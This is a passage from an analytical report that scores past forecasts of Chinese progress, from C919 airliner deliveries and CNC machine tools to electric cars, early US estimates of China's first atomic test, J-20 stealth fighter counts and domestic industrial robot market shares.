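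The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are measuring different things. Without controls, SMIC would probably have bought EUV machines from ASML and might now be making 5 nm chips or better, mostly with foreign equipment. With them, it makes older chips at a higher cost, and more of its equipment comes from Chinese firms. Forecasts of chip production made before 2019 therefore tended to miss that controls would slow China's progress, while forecasts about machines missed that controls would speed it up. Hutcheson's comparison with South Korea and Taiwan had the same gap, because chipmakers there could always buy foreign machines. Those countries' failure to build their own was therefore a weaker guide to what China would do once it could not buy them.

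## Where did China take longer than its planners forecast?

Domestic lithography machines arrived years later than planners forecast, and so did airliners, jet engines, machine tools and medical scanners. These last four industries were chosen because they were late, so they show how delays build up, not how often they happen. The count of 14 targets met out of 40 is a better guide to frequency.

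### The C919's dates

In November 2015 COMAC unveiled the C919 and promised a first flight in 2016 and a first delivery in 2019. The plane first flew in May 2017 and received its Chinese type certificate, the approval of its design, in September 2022, according to 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha. COMAC delivered the first one to China Eastern Airlines on 9 December 2022 (Global Times, *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level*, 2026). Blaugher and colleagues put the first delivery in 2023, but that was when the plane began carrying passengers. Their date would raise the slip ratio from 1.75 to 2.

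| Milestone | Forecast made in 2015 | Event | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C919 first flight | 2016 (COMAC) | May 2017 | 2.0 in whole years, 1.3 in months |
| C919 first delivery | 2019 (COMAC) | December 2022 | 1.75 |
| C919 first delivery | 2020 (Green Book) | December 2022 | 1.4 |
| Widebody first delivery | 2025 (Green Book) | Not yet | At least 1.1 |
| CJ-1000A engine in commercial use | 2025 (Green Book) | Not yet | At least 1.1 |

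The Green Book's date for the first delivery was a year more cautious than COMAC's, and nearer.

Most of the C919's delay came after its first flight. If COMAC's dates meant the end of 2016 for the first flight and the end of 2019 for the first delivery, the plane flew five months late and was first delivered 36 months late. Certification took 64 months from the first flight, and the pandemic came during that time.

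The widebody is further behind. The planners wanted COMAC to deliver a 280-seat jet by 2025, but that year the plane, now called the C929, was still in detailed design. Blaugher and colleagues cite a South China Morning Post report, based on one unnamed source, that the plane will carry its first passengers by 2035. If that date holds, the slip ratio will be 2.

### How many C919s a year?

COMAC planned to deliver 75 C919s in 2025. It cut the target to 25 during the year and delivered 15, Chen reports in Aviation Week (*C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target*). Air Data News (2026) puts deliveries at 16. The aviation consultancy IBA had called COMAC's plans too ambitious. Aviacionaldia (2025), an aviation news site, reported in September that IBA forecast 18 deliveries that year, 25 in 2026 and about 45 in 2027.

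The airlines were nearly as optimistic as COMAC. China's three big state carriers together expected 32 C919s in 2025, according to Travel Extra's *COMAC slashes C919 delivery target by two thirds as supply chain creaks*. They received fewer than half of those, but still expected 33 in 2026, according to Chen's *China’s Airlines Expect 33 Comac C919 Deliveries In 2026*.

COMAC delivered 11 C919s in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, it would deliver about 15 for the year. Deliveries could speed up late in the year, as they did in 2025, when COMAC had delivered only five by the time the press reported the target cut in September and delivered about ten more by December. A similar rush would bring the 2026 total to about 21.

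| Forecaster | For 2025 | Signed error | For 2026 | Signed error if 15 to 21 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMAC, original target | 75 | +60 | | |
| COMAC, revised target | 25 | +10 | | |
| Three state airlines | 32 | +17 | 33 | +12 to +18 |
| IBA | 18 | +3 | 25 | +4 to +10 |
| Same number as the year before | 13 | −2 | 15 | −6 to 0 |

IBA's forecast for 2025 was much closer than COMAC's, but IBA made it when most of the year had passed. Its 2026 forecast is a fairer test and looks too high. Repeating the previous year's number was slightly more accurate than IBA's forecast for 2025 and may be again for 2026.

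The US suspension of engine exports in 2025 cannot explain most of the C919's shortfall of 60 planes, though the trade press often blames American export policy. The suspension came in May and lasted about five weeks, a tenth of a year, and COMAC had managed only 13 planes in 2024, before any suspension. The C919 has 48 American suppliers, 26 European and 14 Chinese, by Travel Extra's count. It flies on the LEAP-1C engine from CFM, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French firm Safran, and AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, calls that engine the programme's biggest structural weakness.

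Problems inside the factory also caused delays. The South China Morning Post reported labour shortages on the C919 line, according to Air Data News. In December 2026 the aviation research firm CAPA reported in *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* that COMAC's deliveries had fallen 35% that year. CAPA blames trade tensions over engines and avionics as well as aircraft programmes that are still maturing, and argues that each makes the other worse.

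COMAC's production history would have predicted C919 output better than its plan did. COMAC began delivering the smaller C909, a regional jet formerly called the ARJ21, in 2015, and a decade later it was making 20 to 30 a year. To build 75 C919s in 2025, it would have had to make a larger plane at about three times that rate in only the C919's third full year of deliveries.

Weak demand did not hold back the C919. COMAC reported 1,061 orders for the plane in September 2023, which would take about 70 years to fill at the 2025 delivery rate. Each C919 in service also flies nearly as often as an Airbus A320, at 3.2 flights a day against 3.7, according to industry data cited by Global Times, a state-owned newspaper.

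### A small miss at home, and a long wait in Europe

The planners wanted Chinese-made mainline jets, the class above regional jets, to take 10% of the home market by 2025. Blaugher and colleagues put the share at 7%, based on the 13 C919s that COMAC delivered in 2024. That implies a market of about 186 planes, so six more would have met the target. Measured from zero in 2015, the progress ratio is 0.7. The planners' target was much more cautious than COMAC's output plan of 75 planes, which would have been about 40% of a market that size.

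Those percentages describe one year's purchases. Airlines keep planes for decades, so the Chinese share of flights is lower. *国产航发CJ-1000A进入适航收官 国产替代加速打开产业链空间* (2026), from the Chinese investor news site 中财网, puts Chinese-built jets at 4.5% of flights, even though COMAC has delivered 188 C909s and 43 C919s.

COMAC faces almost no competition in China's regional jet market. Chinese airlines have bought no foreign regional jets since C909 deliveries began, and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer closed its plant in Harbin. The C909 has a shorter range than comparable jets and burns more fuel, but China's biggest airlines are state-owned.

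China missed its planners' targets for shares of the world aircraft market. They wanted 10 to 20% of the market for turboprops (propeller planes with turbine engines), but China sells hardly any abroad. They wanted 15% of the helicopter market, where American and European firms hold at least 90%. The target for small private and business planes was 40%. The size of that miss is unclear because Blaugher and colleagues give only an indirect measure, which is that China's two largest aviation companies earn 2% of the revenue of the world's top 100 aerospace firms.

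To sell the C919 widely abroad, COMAC needs approval from regulators other than China's. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began evaluating the plane in 2021. In March 2024 it called the C919 "too new" to approve by 2026 (Lim, 2024, *China’s homegrown 737 competitor has to wait a while*). A year later it expected to need another three to six years, which would put approval between 2028 and 2031.

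EASA's forecast has held so far. In July 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026, South China Morning Post) reported that European pilots were finishing their flight tests. Those tests are part of the third of four steps, and the article's sources warned that approval was not imminent. EASA was unusually well placed to make this forecast because it was predicting how long its own work would take.

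### Why a working engine is not yet a product

The planners wanted the CJ-1000A, a Chinese engine designed for the C919, in commercial use by 2025. At the start of December 2026 it still had no certificate. 于, citing the South China Morning Post, writes that the engine has passed most of its certification tests and that people in the industry hope for approval in 2027 or 2028.

Approval of the engine will not put it into airline service. According to 于, a new engine has to get through several stages, and most of them come after engineers have a version that runs well:

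- **Extreme conditions.** The engine must cope with high altitude, ice, swallowed water and bird strikes. Engineers run many of these tests on ground rigs or in chambers that imitate high altitude, then analyse the data for the regulator.
- **The aircraft again.** Fitting a different engine to an approved airliner counts as a major design change. COMAC will have to show again that the structure can bear the loads, that the wing behaves as expected, and that the engine works with the airframe and flight controls.
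- **The factory.** Regulators also check that the manufacturer can keep producing engines of the same quality.
- **Ordinary service.** Only airline flying will show whether the engine is as economical and easy to maintain as its makers hope. They aim for 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C.

A prototype only has to work under the care of its builders, while a certified engine has to work for customers, and its maker needs the records to prove that it will. Some of that proof only comes with time. In June 2026 the first C919s went in for C-checks, their first deep maintenance (Chen, *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*, 2026). Inspectors abroad want the results as evidence of durability. A bigger budget could not have produced that evidence much sooner, because the planes had to fly for three years first.

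The score for the CJ-1000A therefore depends on what "commercial use" means. If certification in 2027 or 2028 is enough, the slip ratio will be 1.2 or 1.3. If airlines have to be flying it, the ratio will be higher, perhaps 1.5 or 1.6. That estimate assumes approval of the re-engined C919 takes half as long as the original's 64 months, which would put the engine in service around 2030 or 2031. The assumption is only a guess, and re-approval could go faster because the airframe is already familiar.

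Forecasts that skip these stages predict dates that are too early. In November 2026, 中财网 relayed a brokerage note that predicted mass production would begin soon after certification ended and suppliers would receive many orders. The note didn't mention re-approval of the aircraft. Brokers who recommend shares in those suppliers have little reason to emphasize that step.

Blaugher and colleagues point out that many countries, including China, have built good military jet engines, but only three companies in the world make commercial ones. China developed fighter aircraft sooner than American officials had forecast, but fighters do not need a certificate from a civil regulator.

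The engine's purpose may also be narrower than the 2015 plan suggests. 于 quotes Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, as saying that the aim is to guarantee supply and give airlines more choice, and that there is no plan to replace imported engines altogether. Even if airlines rarely bought the engine, it could still protect COMAC from another export halt.

### Machine tools

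Machine tools cut and shape the metal parts of other machines, and the advanced ones run under computer numerical control (CNC). China's planners wanted Chinese firms to hold 80% of the home market for these advanced tools by 2025. The share usually cited is about 33%, which is 47 points below the target. That figure is rough because Blaugher and colleagues reached it by subtraction. The Japanese firms Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens hold 69% of China's CNC market, which leaves 31% for all other firms, Chinese and foreign.

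All three firms are best known in this industry for control systems, the computers that steer the machines, so the 69% probably describes the market for those systems. A month before the Green Book came out, The Hans India (2015) described the showroom of the Dalian Machine Tools Group in north-eastern China, where most of the Chinese-built machines had control panels by Fanuc or Siemens. Each sale of such a machine counts as Chinese in machine sales but as foreign in control system sales. The remaining 31% includes any other foreign suppliers, so the Chinese share is at most 31%.

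An older measure looks far better for China. In 2012 China bought $37.3 billion of machine tools and imported $13.3 billion, according to official statistics compiled by the consultancy InterChina, so 64% of its purchases came from factories in China, including foreign-owned ones. InterChina thought the statistics were probably too optimistic, but even a lower share would show that China made most of its own machine tools before the plan began, and that its difficulty was with the most capable machines.

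For those, Blaugher and colleagues give a Chinese-owned share of 8% in 2018 and 16% in 2022. The share doubled in four years but was still 64 points below the planners' 80% target for 2025. A forecast of no change from 2018 would have been 8 points too low for 2022.

The delay happened because local governments moved their subsidies to robots and some toolmakers went bankrupt. The survivors compete mainly on price. They now hold over 99% of the market for the simplest machines, but in 2024 Chinese CNC makers' revenue fell 5.2% and their profit fell 76.6%, which leaves them little to spend on better models. They also depend on foreign parts. The planners wanted 80% of ball screws, guide rails and spindles, the parts that move and hold things precisely, to be Chinese by 2025, but foreign firms control 90% of China's market for high-end ball screws.

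State media now expect 60% of the high-quality CNC equipment China buys to be made there by 2030, up from about 20% now, according to All About Industries, a German trade site. The forecast is close to the 64% China would reach if the share keeps doubling every four years from 16% in 2022. If the share keeps rising two points a year, it will reach 32%. The current 20% is closer to the slower path, which would give 22% in 2025, than to the faster one, which would give 27%. The comparison is loose because the 20% appears to include foreign-owned factories in China and the 16% does not.

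European, Japanese and American firms still hold about 70% of the world's high-end machine tool market, and Jiemian reports that Chinese users also see a gap in high-precision finishing. Jiemian's *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom* includes a Turkish executive's prediction that Chinese machines could dominate in Europe within five years. It also gives an estimate that Chinese machines can meet about 90% of market demand, though that doesn't mean they will win the orders.

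### Medical devices

By 2025 the planners wanted hospitals to buy 70% of their high-value medical devices from domestic suppliers. The 2024 figures from Blaugher and colleagues vary by type of device:

| Device | Domestic share in 2024 | Signed error against 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Life support | 52% | +18 |
| Laboratory diagnostics | 46% | +24 |
| Medical imaging | 26% | +44 |

Medical imaging was the hardest case from the start, when Chinese firms had under 20% of the market for several advanced machines, including CT and MRI scanners. A forecast that their share of imaging as a whole would stay at about 20% would have been about 6 points too low, but much more accurate than the planners' forecast.

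By 2022, the sales trend in CT scanners also showed that Chinese makers would not reach a 70% share in 2025. GE, Philips and Siemens sold 87% of the scanners China bought in 2015 and 63% in 2022, a loss of 3.4 points a year. At that rate they would still have had 53% in 2025, leaving 47% for all other makers, including foreign ones.

The size of the shortfall again depends on whether the count includes foreign-owned factories in China. The 26% for imaging probably counts Chinese suppliers only, so it would be higher if it included production that foreign firms have moved to China.

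Parts held back Chinese scanner makers, as they did toolmakers. The planners wanted domestic suppliers to provide 80% of core components, but many high-end X-ray tubes, X-ray detectors and high-voltage generators still come only from foreign companies.

The need for official approval does not by itself explain the delay here, because medicines also need it and Chinese firms met both drug targets. The planners wanted 20 to 30 innovative drugs in commercial production by 2025, and Chinese regulators approved 26 in 2022 alone. Blaugher and colleagues credit reforms that began in 2015 and sped up drug approvals. The drug targets were also counts, and China met count targets far more often than market-share targets.

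## Where did China arrive sooner than outsiders forecast?

China succeeded earlier than forecast with electric cars, solar panels and stealth fighters. This section covers only early successes, so it cannot show how often China beats forecasts. In civilian industry, the clearest dated forecasts that China beat came from its own planners. The best evidence that outsiders underestimated China comes from declassified US intelligence estimates and a US defence secretary's speeches.

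### Two plans for electric cars

In April 2012 the State Council adopted a plan for battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids. China Daily (2012) reported that the goal was for the industry to make and sell 500,000 by 2015 and more than 5 million by 2020. Both figures are cumulative. *Energy saving and new energy automotive industry development plan 2012-2020*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, turns these goals into estimates of what would happen. The state-run magazine Beijing Review (2012) was more cautious, warning that charging infrastructure was insufficient and that the young industry badly needed a better business model.

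China's electric vehicle industry stayed well behind its 2020 goal of 5 million vehicles until late in the decade. BYD, now one of the industry's largest companies, sold only 69,222 electric vehicles in 2015, including buses and other commercial vehicles. By the end of 2020 China had 4.92 million electric vehicles on the road, according to ICCT's *China's New Energy Vehicle Industrial Development Plan for 2021 to 2035* (2021), a briefing from a clean-transport research group. About 1.1 million of those were sold in 2020, so the total a year earlier was roughly 3.8 million, 1.2 million short of the goal. The 2020 total was within 2% of the goal, and the industry may have reached it, because the count leaves out vehicles already scrapped.

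The planners' later forecasts were much too low.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million electric vehicles in total by 2020 | 2012 | 4.92 million on the road | At most 2% too high |
| 3 million Chinese-brand electric cars in 2025 | 2015 | About 10 million in 2024 | Less than a third of the outcome |
| About 20% of new vehicle sales in 2025 | 2020 | About 50% by 2024 | About 30 points too low |

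Blaugher and colleagues say China met the 2015 target of 3 million cars a year from Chinese brands in 2021, when sales reached 3.5 million. However, they describe those as cars produced in China, which could include cars from foreign-owned factories. If so, Chinese brands would have needed at least 86% of sales to pass 3 million that year. They held about 91% in 2024, so they probably passed the target in 2021 or 2022, three or four years early.

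The 50% figure comes from *10 years on* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD. The article does not specify whether the figure covers a month or a year, or whether it includes trucks and buses, but even a 40% share would be double the 20% target. If the 11 million electric cars China bought in 2024 were half of its market, a 20% share would be about 4.4 million. Sales probably passed that level in 2022, two years into a five-year forecast, which gives a slip ratio of 0.4.

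According to IMD, Western analysts thought Made in China 2025 was too ambitious when it came out. Applied to electric cars, that view was less accurate than the plan.

### How an S-curve changes the direction of errors

New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Plotted over time, their market share forms an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

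share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here *t* is the year, *m* is the year the share reaches half, and *r* sets how fast buyers switch. On this curve, the ratio of buyers who have switched to buyers who have not grows by the same factor every year.

Suppose that ratio doubles every year in a hypothetical market, starting from a 1% share. The table shows the result of assuming that the last year's gain will repeat in each of the next three years.

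| Year of forecast | Share then | Last year's gain | Forecast for three years later | Outcome | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2 points | 10% | 24% | −15 |
| 4 | 14% | 6 points | 33% | 56% | −23 |
| 6 | 39% | 15 points | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| 7 | 56% | 17 points | 108% | 91% | +17 |

A straight-line forecast is too low while growth is speeding up and too high once it slows. Electric car sales in China rose from almost nothing in 2012 to 1.1 million in 2020, an average increase of about 140,000 a year. Extending that line gives 1.7 million for 2024, but actual sales were 11 million. The planners' 20% figure implied roughly quadrupling sales in five years, which was far above the straight line but still much too low.

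Early targets tend to be too high because planners at that stage are usually guessing when growth will speed up, not extending a straight line, and they tend to guess too early. In the invented market, a planner who has the right curve but starts it two years too soon would forecast 24% for year 3, when the real share is 7%. After a few years of disappointing sales, the next forecaster lowers expectations just as growth speeds up. The Chinese targets of 2012 and 2020 fit this pattern, although the 2012 target turned out to be only slightly too high.

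Forecasting is hard even for someone who knows about S-curves, because the early years of a product that will stop at 20% of the market look much like those of one that will reach 90%, and some products never take off. Straight-line forecasts can go wrong again near the top of the curve. If electric cars went from about 5% of the Chinese market in 2020 to 50% in 2024, the same yearly gain would take them to 95% by 2028 and past 100% the year after.

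An S-curve also can't explain why Chinese brands won most of the new demand, because it describes only how fast buyers adopt a product. Government rules were part of the reason. From 2015 to 2019, electric cars qualified for subsidies only if they had Chinese-made batteries, so domestic battery makers had little foreign competition while the market was small. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis and subsidised charging points, which eased both of the problems Beijing Review had named. Battery makers also invested in the supply of lithium and graphite. One of them, CATL, now has over 40% of the world market for batteries that store power for electricity grids and industry.

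The 2012 plan projected that battery costs would fall from under 2 yuan per watt-hour in 2015 to under 1.5 yuan in 2020, a drop of only a quarter while the total number of vehicles rose tenfold. If costs fell faster, a forecast based on the plan's figures would have underestimated demand. Intense competition pushed prices down further. Blaugher and colleagues report that most Chinese electric car and battery companies are unprofitable, so a forecaster who assumed that firms would expand only when profitable would have expected slower growth.

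### Solar panels, ships and trains

In 2015 Chinese firms had 47% of the world's solar manufacturing. They now have at least 80% of every stage of the supply chain. The Green Book's 80% target was for the home market, but it clearly was not too ambitious. The planners were also too cautious about demand. China reached its goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in July 2024, six years early. That goal counts capacity regardless of who made the equipment, though nearly all the solar equipment China installs is now Chinese-made.

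Boullenois and colleagues find that Chinese firms gained most in industries that needed heavy investment, had a large home market, often supported by the state, or had no leading foreign company yet. Electric cars met all three conditions. In solar, foreign researchers had developed the underlying technology, but Chinese firms gained by improving production, which they could do faster the more they produced. China's airliners had the investment and the home market but faced two entrenched foreign leaders, and they reached customers years late.

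Shipbuilding was less of a surprise, because China's 53% share of world deliveries in 2024 was almost exactly what the trend before 2015 implied. Chinese yards were slower with the most complex ships. China's planners wanted half of the world market for high-tech vessels by 2025. In 2024, Chinese yards won 48% of new orders for liquefied petroleum gas tankers but only 38% for liquefied natural gas tankers, whose cargo must stay below −160°C.

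A yard takes years to build a natural gas tanker, so orders are a better basis for a forecast than the latest deliveries. China delivered about 20% of these tankers in 2024, but its 38% share of orders suggests that its share of deliveries will rise. Buyers' doubts about quality may slow the rise. The Green Book also called for a 100,000-ton cruise ship by 2025, and the first one built in China entered service in 2023, which gives a slip ratio of 0.8.

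Over 70% of the tonnage Chinese yards built between 2019 and 2024 went to owners outside China. High-speed rail, by contrast, expanded within China, from 417 miles of line in 2008 to over 12,000 in 2015 and nearly 28,000 in 2023. China had required foreign train makers to form joint ventures and hand over technology in return for a part in the work. Its imports of railway equipment fell 62% between 2015 and 2023.

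Planners expected the train makers to repeat that success abroad, but foreign sales were only 16% of the total in 2020–23, against goals of 30% for 2020 and 40% for 2025. Exports fell from $5.4 billion in 2015 to $3.8 billion in 2023. The foreign share of sales may now rise because the home network is nearly complete and domestic sales are shrinking.

### The first atomic test

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American intelligence agencies had been forecasting the date for years, and many of their secret estimates are now public. These estimates are a useful test of official forecasts because the analysts wrote them for their government, not for voters or investors.

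| Forecast | When the first test would come | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, December 1960 | Possibly during 1963 | About a year too early |
| Air Force, early 1961 | Possibly in late 1961 | Three years too early |
| All agencies, April 1962 | After 1963, perhaps by several years | Right |
| Air Force dissent, late 1962 | 1963 or 1964 | Right |
| All agencies, July 1963 | Late 1964 or 1965, given normal difficulties | Right |
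| All agencies, August 1964 | After the end of 1964 | At least two months too late |

The first two forecasts come from declassified papers collected in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). Both date from soon after the Soviet Union stopped helping China's nuclear programme in 1960, which slowed it badly. The joint estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) allowed for that delay. It was right about China's first nuclear test in 1964, though "several years" could have fit a wide range of dates.

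The last forecast before the test was the worst of the joint forecasts, even though it drew on the best photographs. CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) reported that a test site at Lop Nur in western China could be ready in about two months. But the analysts knew of only one Chinese reactor that could make plutonium, at Baotou. They thought it had started in late 1963 at the earliest and would need at least 18 months to supply a bomb, which ruled out a test before mid-1965. They admitted that finishing a test site with no bomb to test made little sense, but noted that other Chinese programmes had also progressed unevenly.

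The bomb contained enriched uranium, not plutonium. A year earlier, the U.S. State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) had concluded that the uranium plant at Lanzhou could not produce weapon-grade material before 1966, and more probably not until 1968 or 1969. The analysts thought the plant needed at least twice its existing floor space, and photographs showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. But Lanzhou was producing weapon-grade uranium by late 1963, according to Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014).

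The July 1963 estimate counts as correct on the date of China's nuclear test, but it was badly wrong about how China would get there, partly because the Americans assumed China would begin with plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had. Two mistakes offset each other for a year, but not after that.

Others made more accurate forecasts in the final weeks. In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts still thought a test after 1964 more likely, unless China had a reactor they had not found. On 29 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, nevertheless announced that an explosion might come soon. The August estimate had also allowed for a test before the end of the year, a hedge of the kind Burr calls "saving" language.

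### The stealth fighter

In 2009 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, wanted to stop buying F-22 stealth fighters after 187 aircraft. Critics said this would put American control of the air at risk, and Gates answered with forecasts that China would have few "fifth-generation" fighters, American officers' term for planes like the F-22 that combine stealth with advanced sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo* reports that in April he cited intelligence that Russia would have one in service in 2016 and China in 2020.

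On 1 June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told airmen in Alaska that China would have "zero" fifth-generation aircraft in 2020 and "a few hundred" in 2025. In July he told the Economic Club of Chicago that China was "projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft by 2020" and only "a handful" by 2025. The 2020 forecast stayed the same, but the 2025 forecast fell from a few hundred to a handful in about six weeks.

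The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, first flew in January 2011. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators soon after that this was perhaps six months to a year sooner than American intelligence had estimated. He also gave new figures, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

| Forecast | J-20s or similar aircraft in 2020 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, June 2009 | 0 | "A few hundred" |
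| Gates, July 2009 | 0 | "A handful" |
| Gates, early 2011 | Perhaps 50 | Perhaps a couple of hundred |
| Outcome | About 50 | About 300 |

The 2025 figure is based partly on a J-20 at an air show that September, whose construction number marked it as the 300th built, according to The EurAsian Times (2025). The number in service may be a little lower.

The forecast of "zero" was wrong, but the date behind it was not far out. The defence ministry announced in September 2017 that the J-20 had entered service (China Daily, *China's J-20 fighter jet put into service*, 2017). In *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?*, CSIS doubts whether the plane was ready for combat at that point, and the air force said it had reached combat units only in February 2018 (Air Recognition, *China puts J-20 fighter jet into air force combat service*). Counting from 2009 to the forecast year of 2020, the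 slip ratio is 0.7 for 2017 and 0.8 for 2018. Both are within the allowed error of 30% of the forecast period.

Gates had a reason to play down the Chinese threat in 2009, since he was defending a cut. In January 2011, though, he objected to critics who said he had ended F-22 production partly because he expected no comparable Chinese jet until 2020, The Washington Times (2011) reported. The paper also quoted the head of naval intelligence admitting that his analysts had underestimated how fast China was moving. Critics told the paper that American analysts had been underestimating Chinese weapons for over a decade, but critics rarely list overestimates, such as the Air Force's expectation of a Chinese atomic test in 1961.

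Gates also argued that numbers mattered more than the date of the first plane. He stood by his view that the United States would keep a "vast disparity" in deployed stealth fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In Chicago he had projected that the United States would have about 1,700 of them in 2025. If it had built that many, it would have had nearly six for every J-20, not the hundreds that "a handful" implied.

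## How have forecasts about Chinese robots fared?

Chinese planners in 2015 overestimated how much market share the country's robot makers would gain, but a forecast made in 2020 by extending the trend would have been too low. The Green Book called for Chinese brands to hold 50% of the home market for industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, lift and assemble in factories, by 2020 and 70% by 2025. According to the research firm MIR, whose data Blaugher and colleagues use, Chinese brands held 18% in 2015 and 52% in the first three quarters of 2024. That is a gain of 34 percentage points out of the 52 needed to reach the 2025 target, a progress ratio of 0.65.

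In *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, puts Chinese suppliers' share of robots installed in China at 30% in 2020 and 57% in 2024. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports the federation's figures for 2025, when Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed in China, or 55%.

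| Year | Target | Chinese share | Counted by | Signed error (points) | Progress ratio from 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | 18% | MIR | | |
| 2020 | 50% | 30% | Federation | +20 | 0.38 |
| 2024 | 70%, a year later | 52% | MIR | +18 | 0.65 |
| 2024 | 70%, a year later | 57% | Federation | +13 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 70% | 55% | Federation | +15 | 0.71 |

The last two ratios combine MIR's starting level with the federation's outcome. In 2024 the federation's estimate of Chinese brands' share was five points above MIR's. If the same gap applied in 2025, MIR's method would give a share of about 50% and a ratio of 0.62. Either way, Chinese brands achieved between three-fifths and three-quarters of the planned gain.

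Chinese robot makers' market share rose by about 2.4 points a year from 2015 to 2020, then by almost 7 points a year until 2024. A forecaster who saw the planners miss by 20 points in 2020 and extended the trend since 2015 would have predicted 42% for 2025. That would have been 13 points too low, nearly as large an error as the planners' 15-point miss for 2025.

Chinese brands' share of robot sales in China then slipped in 2025, when they sold 15% more robots there and foreign brands sold 27% more. The reason is unclear. In 2024 Chinese brands had 85% of sales to metal and machinery firms, 59% of sales to electronics makers, and a little under half of sales to all other industries combined, including car makers. Car makers bought 38% more robots in 2025, which probably helped foreign brands, but metal and machinery firms bought 44% more, which should have helped Chinese ones.

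### Units, value and Kuka

The 55% is Chinese makers' share of robots sold. Their share of the money spent is lower, because they compete on price and do best in simpler models. Boullenois and colleagues cite 2021 figures in which Chinese firms had 34% of the home market for light six-axis arms, which have six joints and can reach a point from any angle, but only 18% for heavy ones. They had 17% for SCARA robots, which swing in a flat plane to pick up and place small parts.

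If the average Chinese robot sold for half the price of the average foreign one, Chinese brands would have 55% of the units but only 38% of the revenue. They would need to charge about 82% of the foreign price, on average, to take half the revenue. If the planners meant revenue, they missed by more than 15 points.

The same gap appears in world sales. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, so Chinese brands' home sales alone made up 32% of the total. Yet Blaugher and colleagues found that Estun, Siasun and Efort, three of the main Chinese makers, each had under 2% of the world market by value.

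Kuka, Midea's German subsidiary, is the only Chinese-owned company with a large share of the world market by value, at 11.5%. Boullenois and colleagues note that Midea's purchase of Kuka is the only change in China's position among the world's ten largest robot companies since 2015.

Whether a count includes Kuka can therefore matter more than several years of growth by other Chinese firms. As a rough illustration, suppose Kuka's share of the robots sold in China equals its share of the world market by value. If the 55% excludes Kuka, adding it would give about 67%, close to the target. If the 55% includes Kuka, removing it would give about 44%. Kuka's robots are expensive, so its real share of units in China is probably smaller, but including or excluding it would still move the result by several percentage points.

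Midea's purchase of Kuka only partly indigenized Kuka's technology. Midea owns the designs, but that doesn't show that Chinese engineers could have produced them. Ownership does have practical value. Blaugher and colleagues report that Kuka arms now help to automate Chinese military production lines.

Trade figures measure where robots are made. In 2025 China's exports of industrial robots grew 48.7% and passed its imports for the first time, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *向“险处难处”走，国产工业机器人这样精准补位* (2026). Those exports include robots that foreign companies build in China.

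### Gears, screws and sensors

Planners aimed for a 70% Chinese share of key robot parts. Blaugher and colleagues estimated the share at 30% overall, but 80 to 90% for medium-quality parts.

The most important parts are the actuators, which move the joints. Cheung (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, compares them to muscles because they turn energy into movement. In a typical actuator, a motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer, a very precise gearbox, slows the motion and increases the turning force. In joints that need to push in a straight line, a screw converts the rotation into linear motion. In a ball screw, a nut travels along a threaded shaft on rolling balls. A planetary roller screw uses threaded rollers and can carry heavier loads, so humanoid robots use it in the thighs and arms.

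*New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung 2025) examines the supply chain part by part. Combined with the other sources, its figures show that individual parts vary widely around the 30% average.

| Part | What it does | Chinese position in the home market |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic reducer | Light gear for wrists, arms and fingers | Disputed: 70% in 2022, or at most 62% |
| RV reducer | Strong gear for the base and heavy joints | Over 80% made in China, by one maker's estimate |
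| Joint motor | Supplies the motion | Over half |
| Encoder | Reports the angle of a joint | Foreign firms hold nearly half |
| Six-axis force sensor | Measures push and twist in three directions | One Chinese firm had over 70% of the humanoid segment in 2024 |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a strong straight push | About 20% in 2023, counting imports as foreign |

Sources conflict on Chinese firms' market share in harmonic reducers. Boullenois and colleagues report that Chinese brands had 70% of the home market in 2022 and that one firm, Leaderdrive, had over half. Cheung puts Leaderdrive at 26% in 2023 and the Japanese leader, Harmonic Drive Systems, at 38% in 2022, which leaves at most 62% for all other firms. Depending on which source is right, Chinese firms either reached 70% three years early or had not reached it in 2022.

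The estimate for RV reducers comes from the chief scientist of Chietom, a government-backed manufacturer. He also says that about 90% of the equipment for making them is imported, mostly from Japan. As production has moved to China, much of the country's dependence on imports has shifted from the reducers to the machine tools used to make them.

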